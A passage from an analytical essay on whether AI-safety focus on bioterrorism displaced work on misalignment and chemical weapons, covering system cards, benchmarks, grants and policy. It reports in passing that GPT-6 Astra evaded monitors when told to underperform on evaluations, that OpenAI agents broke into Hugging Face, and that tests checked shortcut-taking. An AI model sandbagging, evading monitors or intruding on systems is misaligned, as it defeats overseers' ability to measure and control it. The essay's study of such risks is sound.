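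OpenAI's system cards now also give alignment a lot of space. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes 23 pages to alignment and another 28 to whether people can monitor the model's reasoning, before the chapter on biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement begins on page 71. For example, testers gave the model a broken search tool to see whether it would admit the problem. They also planted a forbidden shortcut in some difficult hacking exercises and recorded whether the model used it.

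Biology can still get the most attention within the chapter on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has three groups of biological and chemical evaluations, compared with two for cybersecurity and two for AI self-improvement. The third biological and chemical group exists because OpenAI reports biological tests for both the High and Critical levels, but reports tests for only one level in each of the other categories.

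#### The earlier cards

The older cards were much shorter and mostly gave each risk similar prominence. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, from March 2023, listed 12 areas of concern, including conventional and unconventional weapons (as a single area), cybersecurity, and "risky emergent behaviors", which included seeking power and making long-term plans. Anthropic's card for Claude 3, from March 2024, described three sets of tests for catastrophic risks, covering autonomous replication, biology and cybersecurity.

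Google DeepMind departed further from the pattern that critics describe. The main dangerous-capability evaluations its researchers published in March 2024 covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and a model's ability to reason about itself. None covered biology, although Google separately tested Gemini 1.5 for knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear weapons.

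Tests related to loss of control therefore existed from the start, but nearly all of them tested whether a model was able to do something, such as copy itself, and gave little evidence of whether it would try. Anthropic's first broad assessment of a model's alignment came with Opus 4 in May 2025, the release for which the company activated ASL-3. Models in 2023 rarely worked alone for long, so there was less behaviour to assess then, but a critic could argue that the assessment would still have come sooner if Anthropic had spent less time on biology.

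### What a test costs

Page counts can be misleading because the most expensive tests often take up the least space. The Fable 5.1 card has two pages on human-run tests of chemical and biological risk and eleven on automated tests of biological risk.

Researchers write the questions or build the simulated environment for an automated test once, and can then run the test on each new model for little more than the price of the computing. A study with human participants needs new people every time. The company has to recruit and pay them, train them to use the model and supervise them as they do the tasks, and then experts have to grade the results. A laboratory study, such as Active Site's, also needs benches, materials and safety staff.

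Anthropic's planning exercises are smaller but still take a lot of work. For Fable 5.2, 16 people worked on a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another 16 worked on one about rare earths. Each person had up to 16 hours, for a total of at most 512 hours before grading. According to passages of the card that Mowshowitz quotes, graders thought that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2, the company's second biological threshold, at which a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

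By comparison, OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff to see how often it misbehaved. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation covered far more tasks than the 32 people writing reports did, though it may well have needed less human labour.

Counting tests therefore tends to understate the effort spent on biology. But most of the money for human studies pays for biologists' time. Peppin and colleagues reviewed four early studies. Three involved Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, and OpenAI's had 50 participants with doctorates in biology. Biology testing is more likely to compete with misalignment work for the engineers who prepare models for testing and for time in the last few weeks before a release.

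Some of the largest costs come from measures other than testing. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools, including when customers are running it, and says this takes significant computing power. In biology, the main cost may be lost business. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and researchers who want fewer restrictions have to apply for access to Mythos.

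### Public benchmarks

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), a study from outside the companies, appears to support the critics. The researchers used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing models) by the capabilities and tendencies in the EU Code of Practice. They first checked the model's judgement against that of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. None of the 194,955 questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or carry out AI research.

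This does not suggest that biology displaced other risks, because biology was not covered much better. Only 17 questions, or about one in 11,500, tested a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Risk in the EU Code | Questions, counted broadly | Questions on the central capability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
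| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 17 on weapons |
| Cyberattack | 1,595 | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0 on evading oversight, replication or AI research |

The broad count is hard to interpret because it includes questions about related tendencies. It has about four times as many questions for CBRN weapons as for loss of control, but 1,353 of the CBRN questions are about lawlessness in general and also count towards cyberattack. Of the 844 questions for loss of control, 813 come under misalignment, and Prandi and colleagues found that these mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. Without those two groups and another 1,857 questions on a general tendency towards harmful use, almost no questions remain for either risk.

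Hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, and discriminatory bias dominated the benchmarks, with 104,640 and 56,249 questions respectively. The paper argues that the dominance of these subjects "crowds out the evaluation of other critical risk factors". If so, testing for everyday harms crowded out testing for catastrophic ones, including biological harms. A simpler explanation is that most of these benchmarks were made to measure knowledge and reasoning, and a wrong answer to any factual question could count as a hallucination.

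The study also provides little evidence about how companies test for dangerous capabilities. It left out a SecureBio benchmark, even though its own survey lists OpenAI and Anthropic as users, and it did not cover confidential tests by outside groups such as METR. Publishing detailed questions about weapons would be risky, so the best biological tests tend to be private.

A newer collection of tests, chosen for their relevance to the Code, gives a different picture. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) groups public safety benchmarks under the same four risks. Its dashboard lists three for CBRN weapons, five for cyberattack, eleven for manipulation and only one for loss of control. Two of the weapons benchmarks and three of the cyberattack benchmarks count towards the scores, as do all the others.

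The loss-of-control benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about whether a model wants power, resources or survival. A model could pick all the reassuring answers and still behave badly as an agent, so the evidence is weak as well as scarce. Testing for loss of control does lag behind testing for weapons, but manipulation has far more benchmarks than weapons do. The researchers included only the benchmarks they thought gave the clearest evidence, so the numbers partly reflect their judgement.

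### Scores for the frameworks

The frameworks themselves have a clearer weakness on loss of control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

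The researchers, from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, found that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped". Companies typically described open research problems where their frameworks should have described safeguards. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had identified yet, because they concentrated on fixed categories such as CBRN weapons and cyberattack. One would expect this if working from early lists of risks had become routine.

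But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, so concern about weapons had not produced complete plans for weapons risks either. The study scored what companies had written down, which can differ from what they do.

Loss of control is also harder to write rules for. A company can try to keep a model from helping a terrorist by blocking certain answers, then pay people to try to get around the block. To show that a model will not escape control, the company has to argue that the model lacks the ability, that other safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. The first argument gets weaker with every new model, and the other two depend on methods that researchers are still developing. Companies might have had little to say about loss of control in their frameworks even if they had never worked on biology.

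#### Changes in 2026

Some of those open research problems have since become working safeguards. OpenAI now requires its most capable models to pass alignment evaluations before its own staff can use them widely. It also monitors the models' reasoning and actions, and an alert can bring in a person who can stop the work. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, after disclosing incidents during cybersecurity tests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the model reached the High level for AI self-improvement, a category closely related to loss of control. No OpenAI model had reached that level in July.

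OpenAI's new safeguards had little to do with biology. The company tightened its controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and again when it realised that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework required protection even inside the company at that level. As with ASL-3, a threshold for one kind of danger led to protection against another, but OpenAI designed this protection from the start to work against misalignment as well as misuse.

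Testing models for dangerous biological knowledge now also requires work on misalignment. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on evaluations without getting caught, the model evaded the company's monitors. A model that did this without being told to could hide dangerous knowledge of viruses, and the virologists who wrote the questions would be unable to tell. Anthropic's alignment chapter for Fable 5.1 therefore includes a check for deliberate underperformance on dangerous-capability evaluations.

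## Where philanthropic money and researchers went

Nonprofit groups write some of the AI risk tests that companies run and do a good deal of alignment research, much of it with money from a small number of donors. Those donors publish many of their grants, so readers can check whether they favoured biology.

### The largest donor

Coefficient Giving is by far the biggest funder of AI safety, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for grant seekers. It made many of the grants described below under its former name, Open Philanthropy. The totals below come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026).

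| Year | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity | AI dollars per biosecurity dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion (forecast for the full year) | Over $150 million (by September) | Not comparable |

AI and biosecurity grants both roughly doubled in 2025, and biosecurity's share of the combined total rose only slightly, from 15.2% to 15.6%. The ratio of AI to biosecurity funding depends on what counts as AI work. Manifund adds up two of Coefficient's public grant lists and gets $409 million for AI safety in 2025, or 6.3 times the biosecurity figure.

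The 2026 figures are not directly comparable, because the AI figure is a forecast for twelve months and the biosecurity figure covers only about eight. Their ratio of 6.7 is therefore not good evidence of a swing towards AI. If AI work received exactly $1 billion, another $35 million for biosecurity by the end of December would bring the ratio back to 5.4.

On a pessimistic assumption, biosecurity grants would have stayed at $30 million in 2025 without the worry about AI-assisted bioterrorism, and AI work would have received the other $35 million. AI work would then have had $386 million instead of $351 million, so the worry would have reduced its funding by about 9%. If biosecurity would have kept its 2024 share anyway, AI work lost about $2 million, or less than 1%. It may have gained if alarm about biological weapons made donors more willing to fund AI safety in general.

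The assumption that biosecurity money would otherwise have gone to other AI risks is probably too harsh. Coefficient is also giving much more to global health and farm animal welfare in 2026, so the money could easily have gone to those causes instead.

Coefficient's largest recent grants are for work on misalignment. In 2026 it approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who became a research director at AISI in 2024. That grant is about as large as everything Coefficient had committed to biosecurity that year by September. Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that may be working against their developers, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years.

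Coefficient Giving says the main limit on its work is staff time. It has separate teams for AI and biosecurity, so biosecurity grants do not take time away from assessing alignment proposals. Some projects are still short of money, as UK AISI's Alignment Project was, and Coefficient expects to keep rejecting good proposals.

### What biosecurity grants pay for

Much of the biosecurity money has nothing to do with AI misuse. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) invited applications in four categories:

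1. ways to stop infections spreading, such as stockpiles of masks, air filters and disinfectant vapours;
2. safeguards and rules for dangerous technology, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and classifiers that detect misuse of AI models;
3. policy and advocacy, including work on mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes made from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones;
4. recruiting and training people for the field.

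Tests of AI models are one part of the second category. Elsewhere in the call, Coefficient suggested studying whether household textiles could replace the filters in a home-made air purifier, or whether a salt-water nasal spray reduces the amount of virus in a patient. Open Philanthropy's list of older biosecurity grants includes two that a donor with no interest in AI might have made: $3.43 million for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, SecureBio's project to detect new pathogens by genetic sequencing, and $450,000 for Brown University's Pandemic Center.

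Concern about AI is still part of the reason for the recent growth. In advertising its biosecurity team's call, Coefficient Giving (2026) mentioned danger from people who use AI to develop weapons and from increasingly capable AI systems themselves. The call refers to "terrorists, states, or AI agents" that might acquire biological weapons. Masks would help against a pathogen whichever of these released it, so some of the biosecurity budget also protects against the consequences of losing control of an AI system.

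### Biological tests in the AI budget

Displacement would be most direct if a donor took money set aside for AI risk and spent it on biological tests. Coefficient did this at least three times under its old name, and a fourth grant may have paid for some biology as well:

- In March 2024, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems to do scientific research, received $2,946,250 over two years. Good Ventures' *FutureHouse* gives the purpose as tests of how well language models can do biology research.
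- In March 2025, SecureBio received $37,000 to find out how experts working as a group would score on its virology test, according to Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio*.
- SecureBio received another $18,550 for an online dashboard of AI models' scores on biology tests.
- In September 2025, RAND received $10 million over three years for Canary, a project to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The grant record, which Longterm Wiki's *RAND* reproduces, does not say how much of this is for biology.

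The first three grants total $3.0 million, about 0.6% of the $519 million Coefficient committed to AI work in 2024 and 2025. Including all of RAND's grant raises the share to 2.5%, although Canary is unlikely to spend everything on biology. Coefficient's public database leaves out some grants, so the real share could be higher, but it would be large only if a great many were missing.

FutureHouse's grant for biology research came from a call for benchmarks of AI agents and made up about 12% of the $25 million Open Philanthropy gave out under that call. Proposals to measure a model's alignment, values or fairness were ineligible, so the money could not have gone to an alignment test. The grant most likely displaced another test of capabilities, perhaps in hacking. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how much agents could do in the real world, in any field, though a critic could still object to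 the exclusion.

Governments used some of the resulting tests. When the British and American institutes jointly tested models in 2024, they used FutureHouse's LAB-Bench as well as Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that the same call had funded.

Biology was not a priority in the next round. In its early 2025 *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations, Open Philanthropy was most interested in four abilities: AI research, adapting to unfamiliar hostile environments, undermining human oversight, and cyberattack. Applicants could propose others if they had a specific threat in mind. Open Philanthropy also thought that skill at AI research would be an early sign of skill at other research, including in biology and weapons. In that case, work on other AI risks would help with biological ones, whereas defenders of the bioterrorism focus usually describe the reverse. None of the five areas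 in that year's *Request for Proposals* on technical AI safety research was biological. They included "sophisticated misbehavior" by language models and making models more transparent.

Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* lists ten AI grants from June 2025, totaling $16.3 million. Three went to research on emergent misalignment or on models whose written reasoning hides what they are doing. None of the ten went to biology. A cyberattack benchmark at Berkeley received $3.39 million, more than the three clearly biological grants combined.

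### Other donors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money mainly for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025. A tally of the 89 recipients by their recent work puts about 86% of the money in AI and 7% in biosecurity. Some recipients work on both, but counting all their money as biosecurity would raise that field's share to only 8.4%. The person who made the tally had the impression that the fund used to support a wider range of causes, including work on nuclear war. If so, people who work on nuclear risk have more reason to complain than people who work on misalignment.

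At the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, biology and misalignment share a programme and could compete directly. In June 2026, Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, set out its four areas in *Resilience in the age of AI*: biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The Foundation was then finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list of recipients, so outsiders cannot tell how it divided the money.

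Zaremba also wrote that OpenAI's early team had thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, but now saw this as "only one part of the puzzle". Critics could reasonably find that change worrying. Manifund reports that in November the programme already had a head of bio-resilience but was still advertising for someone to handle model safety grants. But Michael Belinsky, who had led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, joined the Foundation in July.

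#### The AI Safety Fund

Biology had a larger share of the industry's own fund, the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, set it up with several philanthropic partners in October 2023. The fund had more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. Some of this money paid for SecureBio's 322-question virology test and for about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons by the research firm Nemesys Insights. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes both, along with a laboratory trial of novices that the Forum funded jointly with the charity Sentinel Bio.

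In a notice to its researchers, UCSC (2024), the University of California, Santa Cruz, described biosecurity and cybersecurity as the two critical areas in the fund's latest call. That makes the fund sound narrower than it was, because it had also asked for proposals on AI agents and synthetic content. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, names 11 projects that shared more than $5 million. Judging by their titles and the groups running them, they divide roughly like this:

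| Subject | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4 | Faculty AI, automated red-teaming for biosecurity |
| Cybersecurity | 3 | Morgan State University, people's performance with and without AI tools |
| Agents, oversight and scheming | 4 | Apollo Research, monitors to catch scheming agents |

This round is the best example of possible displacement in any donor's grants, because about a third of the projects that a general AI safety fund chose were in biology. The Forum did not publish the amount for each project, so biology's share of the money could be higher or lower. But the whole fund is worth only about 1% of what Coefficient expected to commit to AI work in 2026 alone, and it announced no new grants in the first ten months of that year.

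Newer funding from industry tends to be for work on AI agents and misalignment. In October 2026 Nvidia promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The data company Mercor is offering $5 million for work on subjects that include misalignment and models' escape from test environments. Manifund's list of subjects for the Mercor funding does not include biology.

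### Research papers

Nobody seems to have counted AI safety papers by the risk they address. The nearest substitute is a 2026 history of the field, which records 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations. It sorts them into 18 directions, but many of these are methods rather than risks, so tests for biology, hacking and misbehaving agents all come under evaluations.

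According to the history, the number of safety papers on a large preprint server also rose, from 351 in 2021 to 890 in 2023 and 3,813 in 2025. Papers on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model and might one day reveal hidden aims, rose from 125 in 2023 to 657 in 2025, somewhat faster than safety papers as a whole. These counts, which come from keyword searches, make it hard to argue that researchers abandoned alignment for bioterrorism, but they cannot show how many papers there would have been without the focus on biology.

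The history's grant figures look worse for misalignment, with about $97 million for evaluations, nearly all from 2024 and 2025, and only about $1 million for interpretability. But most of the evaluations money is the stated budgets of government institutes in countries such as Canada and Australia. These institutes do more than run tests, and certainly more than test for biology. Companies such as Anthropic also specialise in interpretability and don't need grants to do it.

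The literature on biological uplift is small by comparison. A 2026 review found 20 papers, including 11 relevant trials, none of which tested experts in a laboratory. The reviewer did not search systematically and looked only for studies with a comparison group, so the total leaves out most biological benchmarks and anything companies kept private. A trial like Active Site's also takes far more work than a typical paper. Even so, 20 papers over several years cannot have occupied many of the people who wrote thousands of others.

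### Whether the two fields need the same people

Coefficient says AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. It is therefore more plausible that the two fields compete for staff than for Coefficient's money, at least where they require the same skills.

SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025 and drew on virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy, according to Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*. As with the companies' own testing, any competition with alignment is likely to be over engineers. Some of SecureBio's tests measure whether an AI agent can use other software to redesign viral proteins, and someone who can build such a test could probably also build one that measures whether an agent can evade its monitors. Mueller and Donoughe do not say how many engineers SecureBio hired or where they had worked before, so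 the number who would otherwise have chosen alignment is unknown.

Much of the money that pays these engineers was never available for alignment. SecureBio has a contract from CAISI for biological research and development, shares a contract from the EU's AI Office for biological tests, and licenses its tests to AI companies. Its grants from Coefficient and the Frontier Model Forum could more easily have gone to alignment, since both funders also support that work.

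Some alignment funders are recruiting people whom biosecurity groups rarely seek out. Coefficient approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, to start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the money 12 days after the first conversation. Very few of those mathematicians would otherwise work on biosecurity.

People early in their careers are easier to draw into either AI safety or biosecurity. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety, offers up to $200,000 to people who want to move into either field. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants of various kinds, worth $9.15 million, but Manifund does not break them down by field. At that time, all ten projects on BlueDot's public list of ideas for founders were in biosecurity, though it said AI safety projects would follow. Founders with no strong preference might well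 choose a biosecurity project as a result.

Experience in biology can also lead to work on other risks. Nemesys Insights, which had written the prompts on bacterial weapons, was one of the fund's cybersecurity grantees in December 2025. Its new project is a benchmark and uplift study for "ICS", presumably industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. Its biology work seems to have led to this project, unless Nemesys already had cybersecurity specialists.

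## Chemical, explosive and state weapons threats

Chemical weapons ought to benefit from work on biology more than most other risks do, because companies and governments usually put the two in one category. Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson think that chemical weapons have lost out instead, along with explosives and threats from states. The argument that Hersman and Nelson made in February 2026 has four premises:

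1. AI companies and their advisers concentrate on one attacker, an individual who wants to start a pandemic with a virus. They pay much less attention to states and terrorist groups.
2. That case is a poor proxy for the others. Explosives, chemical weapons and biological agents that don't spread from person to person all involve different technical steps, so each needs its own tests.
3. Some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but give no details about chemical or explosive attacks, although they have publicly committed to reducing those risks too.
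4. Smaller attacks can give early warning of larger ones. Someone who explores a chemical or explosive attack with AI today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow".

They want partnerships in which staff with security clearances combine governments' classified intelligence with companies' data on suspicious users. They think the gap exists partly because companies have backed away from some safety commitments, in part because they lack the classified data to fulfil them. If so, chemical and explosive tests might have been scarce even if nobody had worried about a pandemic.

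### The lone attacker

The first premise no longer describes Anthropic well. The company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers groups as well as individuals, and its upper threshold, CB-2, concerns what "a well-resourced team" could do with a model. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic also cited an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes when it explained why it had blocked almost all biology queries on Fable 5.

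States have done more with these weapons than terrorists have. Richard Moulange told 80,000 Hours that the Soviet Union very likely produced large quantities of viable biological weapons, including smallpox. Chemical weapons are also a current problem. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the treaty that bans them. OPCW (2026) reported that more than 100 places in Syria may have been involved in the country's chemical weapons programme, and that its staff had visited 20 of them since March 2025. According to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), inspectors then found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets.

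Neither account of Syria involves AI. A state with a weapons programme already employs specialists, and it can run a freely downloadable model on its own computers, where no company can block the answers. Tests for state threats might therefore be more useful to intelligence agencies than to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot.

### What companies publish

The third premise is the best supported. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy covered all CBRN weapons, but a summary of the system card shows that its threat scenarios and nearly all its tests focused on biology. Six months later, the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 covered chemical, radiological and nuclear risks on a single page and biological tests over several more.

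The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 has the same imbalance. All the automated weapons tests Anthropic reported are biological. Chemistry appears only in exercises where experts try to develop an attack scenario with the model's help and then rate how useful it was. No section is about radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* identifies the newest automated test for the upper threshold as one introduced in May 2026, and that test is about designing RNA.

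The chemists' ratings suggest that more chemical tests would be worthwhile, because there were only three chemists and they disagreed widely. On a scale from 0 to 4 for uplift, two of them gave the model a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. The biologists' median rating was 2.

osint4cbrne, in *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a commentary on weapons monitoring, describes OpenAI as using biological tests to decide whether a model has reached the thresholds for its combined biological and chemical category.

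Companies may run chemical and explosive tests that they don't publish. The need for secrecy is a good reason to withhold the questions, but it doesn't fully explain the missing results, because companies publish scores on virology tests without revealing the questions. It better explains the missing results for nuclear weapons, where even a description of the test might give away classified information.

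Chemistry has had more attention outside the companies. osint4cbrne lists several public benchmarks that include it, one of which has more than 30,000 prompts. They test a model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry, its ability to reason about it, or whether it refuses to help. None tests whether a model could help an analyst use public records to find a hidden weapons programme, a capability that would be useful to defenders.

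### Biology as a proxy

A chemist who has worked on AI evaluations writes in *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* about mentioning an interest in chemical tests and having people assume this meant biological ones. The chemist thinks the two fields can share software and methods but need different questions. Biologists can often organise a test around a particular pathogen or toxin. In chemistry, the danger depends much more on the combination of substance, quantity and intended use, so a list of dangerous chemicals makes a poor test. If biologists design most of the tests, they may not notice what is missing.

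UK AISI's results show that AI models can perform differently in biology and chemistry. On its private question sets, specialists with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook the biologists in early 2024 and were up to 60% better by 2025. Their performance in chemistry lagged behind but was catching up quickly.

On those questions, at least, a biological test would have given a warning before a chemical one. Relying on the biological test therefore errs toward caution, if a warning leads to safeguards against both. Anthropic's safeguards do cover both, so a decision based mostly on biological evidence also added protection against chemical weapons. But answers to written questions don't show how much a model helps with a whole chemical attack, and on that point two of Anthropic's three chemists were more impressed than the typical biologist.

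### What governments and the OPCW have done

AISI's published results on chemistry are mostly about knowledge and laboratory advice. It has published studies of biological design and of novices planning laboratory work, but no equivalent studies for chemistry. The imbalance is similar to Anthropic's but milder.

CAISI's remit names chemical weapons but not explosives or radiological weapons. The US Department of Commerce told CAISI to develop tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. This arrangement resembles the partnership Hersman and Nelson want, although the evaluations CAISI leads are unclassified.

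Companies' lack of information was known two years before Hersman and Nelson wrote. In a 2024 report, the Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction found that AI companies had "inconsistent access" to expertise on chemical and biological threats, according to FedScoop. Mauroni says that office is now defunct, and he doubts that the proposed partnerships will ever happen.

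Unlike the biological weapons treaty, the chemical weapons treaty has a body that carries out inspections, the OPCW. Its scientific advisers discussed AI at a workshop in Brazil in 2017 and covered it in part of a 2018 report. In October 2024, the OPCW and Morocco held a conference on AI in Rabat with 190 participants. OPCW (2025) noted the conference's emphasis on fair access to AI's benefits as well as on its risks. A working group of 15 experts then studied AI during 2025, with funding from the European Union and the United States.

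In OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group warned that AI could reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. Eight of its 16 recommendations are about inspections or the organisation's own staff and tools, such as using AI to process countries' declarations. Others ask the OPCW to:

- keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, and make them aware of the risks;
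- build partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals;
- draw up a list of warning signs of misuse that national authorities can use.

The report does not recommend that the OPCW test leading AI models for their ability to help with chemical weapons. *Mind the Chemical Gap* treats the report as official recognition that AI companies wrongly use biology as a proxy for chemistry, but this criticism is not in the report's summary or recommendations. The commentary that osint4cbrne cites for this criticism dates from November 2025, four months before the report.

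### Severity and frequency

The main argument for putting pandemics first is that a contagious virus can keep spreading after an attack. A reader of the chemist's post made this point and knew of no way to do comparable harm with chemical weapons. The chemist agreed that chemicals do not multiply, but still wanted separate tests because chemistry has its own dangerous capabilities. Moulange rejects the idea that natural viruses are the worst biological threat, because people may be able to engineer worse ones.

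The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites planning trials like the one Anthropic ran on Opus 4 as evidence for concern about biological risks.

Smaller attacks should come first when they are frequent enough to cause more expected deaths than larger ones. Expected deaths per year are the number of attacks expected each year multiplied by the deaths in each. The numbers in this table are invented.

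| | Pandemic attack | Chemical and explosive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attacks per year | 0.0001 (one in 10,000 years) | 2 |
| Deaths per attack | 10,000,000 | 50 |
| Expected deaths per year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Extra deaths per year due to AI | 100 (10% more) | 50 (50% more) |
| Extra deaths that one more testing team would prevent | 1 (1% of them) | 5 (10% of them) |

In this example, a pandemic attack kills 200,000 times as many people as a smaller attack, but smaller attacks are only 20,000 times as frequent, so pandemic attacks cause ten times as many expected deaths. If the chance of a pandemic attack were one in 100,000 per year, expected deaths from the two threats would be equal, and if it were one in a million, smaller attacks would cause ten times as many.

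Nobody knows the real probability that precisely. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports two experts' estimates of how many Americans have the skills and access to misuse viral genomes. One estimate was in the thousands or tens of thousands, and the other was below a hundred. Experts who disagree this much about how many people could carry out an attack can also disagree about which threat is larger.

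The last row of the table matters more for deciding what to test next. Pandemics are the larger threat, but an additional team would do five times as much good working on chemical and explosive attacks, because the example assumes that biology already has good tests and the other subjects have few. Someone can therefore consider pandemics the worst danger and still agree with Hersman and Nelson about where additional effort should go. The result could easily reverse if more biological testing still prevented a large share of the risk, or if one gave extra weight to the collapse of a whole society.

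### What attackers choose

Most attackers prefer simpler means than biological weapons. Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who said that for almost any purpose a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and more predictable. Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. AI can help with planning and logistics, but it helps with other attacks too, so it does not yet give attackers much reason to switch to biological weapons.

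This partly supports Hersman and Nelson, because an attacker who gets help from a chatbot will probably use it for one of the weapons that companies say least about. It also limits their case, because Mauroni's reply to them asked why an angry loner would not simply buy a rifle, and the same question applies to a loner considering a chemical weapon. Mauroni would rather have intelligence agencies pursue particular groups than regulate AI models.

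The fourth premise, about rehearsal, has the least evidence behind it. Hersman and Nelson give no example of an attacker who moved from chemicals or explosives to biology. In the best-known case, the order was reversed. Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to carry out biological attacks, then killed people with the nerve agent sarin in 1994 and 1995. Still, anyone who had investigated the cult's interest in one kind of weapon might have discovered the other. The premise is also mainly a reason to monitor users rather than to test models before release, because those tests measure what a model can do, and only a company's records of how people use it could reveal a rehearsal.

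### Accidents and basic biosecurity

Some critics think the focus on AI-assisted attacks has led people to neglect other biological dangers. The research organisation GovAI argues that assessments have dealt largely with deliberate misuse and too little with biosafety, the prevention of laboratory accidents. According to GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, accidents are more frequent than misuse but usually less severe. AI could lead to more accidents by helping more people attempt advanced experiments, including hobbyists and staff at poorly funded laboratories with little safety training.

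GovAI would require proof of good biosafety before people get access to the riskiest models. It also wants a central register of accidents and near misses, and rules about when automated laboratories must stop an experiment for review. Under its proposals, investors, insurers and funders would also take safety standards into account.

GovAI shows that biosafety deserves more attention, but it does not show that work on misuse took money or staff away from it. It points out that many measures help prevent both accidents and misuse. Tracking dangerous materials, for example, makes them harder to steal and ensures that only trained people handle them. GovAI calls biosafety a foundation for other defences and does not want it to replace work against deliberate attacks.

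CSET based its warning about basic biosecurity gaps partly on American policies that did not clearly define which research was too risky. But it also cited a useful measure in Biden's AI executive order, which required federally funded researchers to use DNA suppliers that screen their orders. Screening makes pathogens harder to get even for attackers who don't use AI. Concern about AI therefore helped close one of the basic gaps, at least on paper.

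### Whether biology caused the gap

Chemical weapons were an example of AI misuse before biology became the leading concern, so they could plausibly have received more attention than they did. In 2022, a year before the Casagrande briefing, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that drug-discovery software could also design potentially toxic molecules. Their paper drew interest from the popular press. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objected that the world already had plenty of chemical weapons without AI inventing more.

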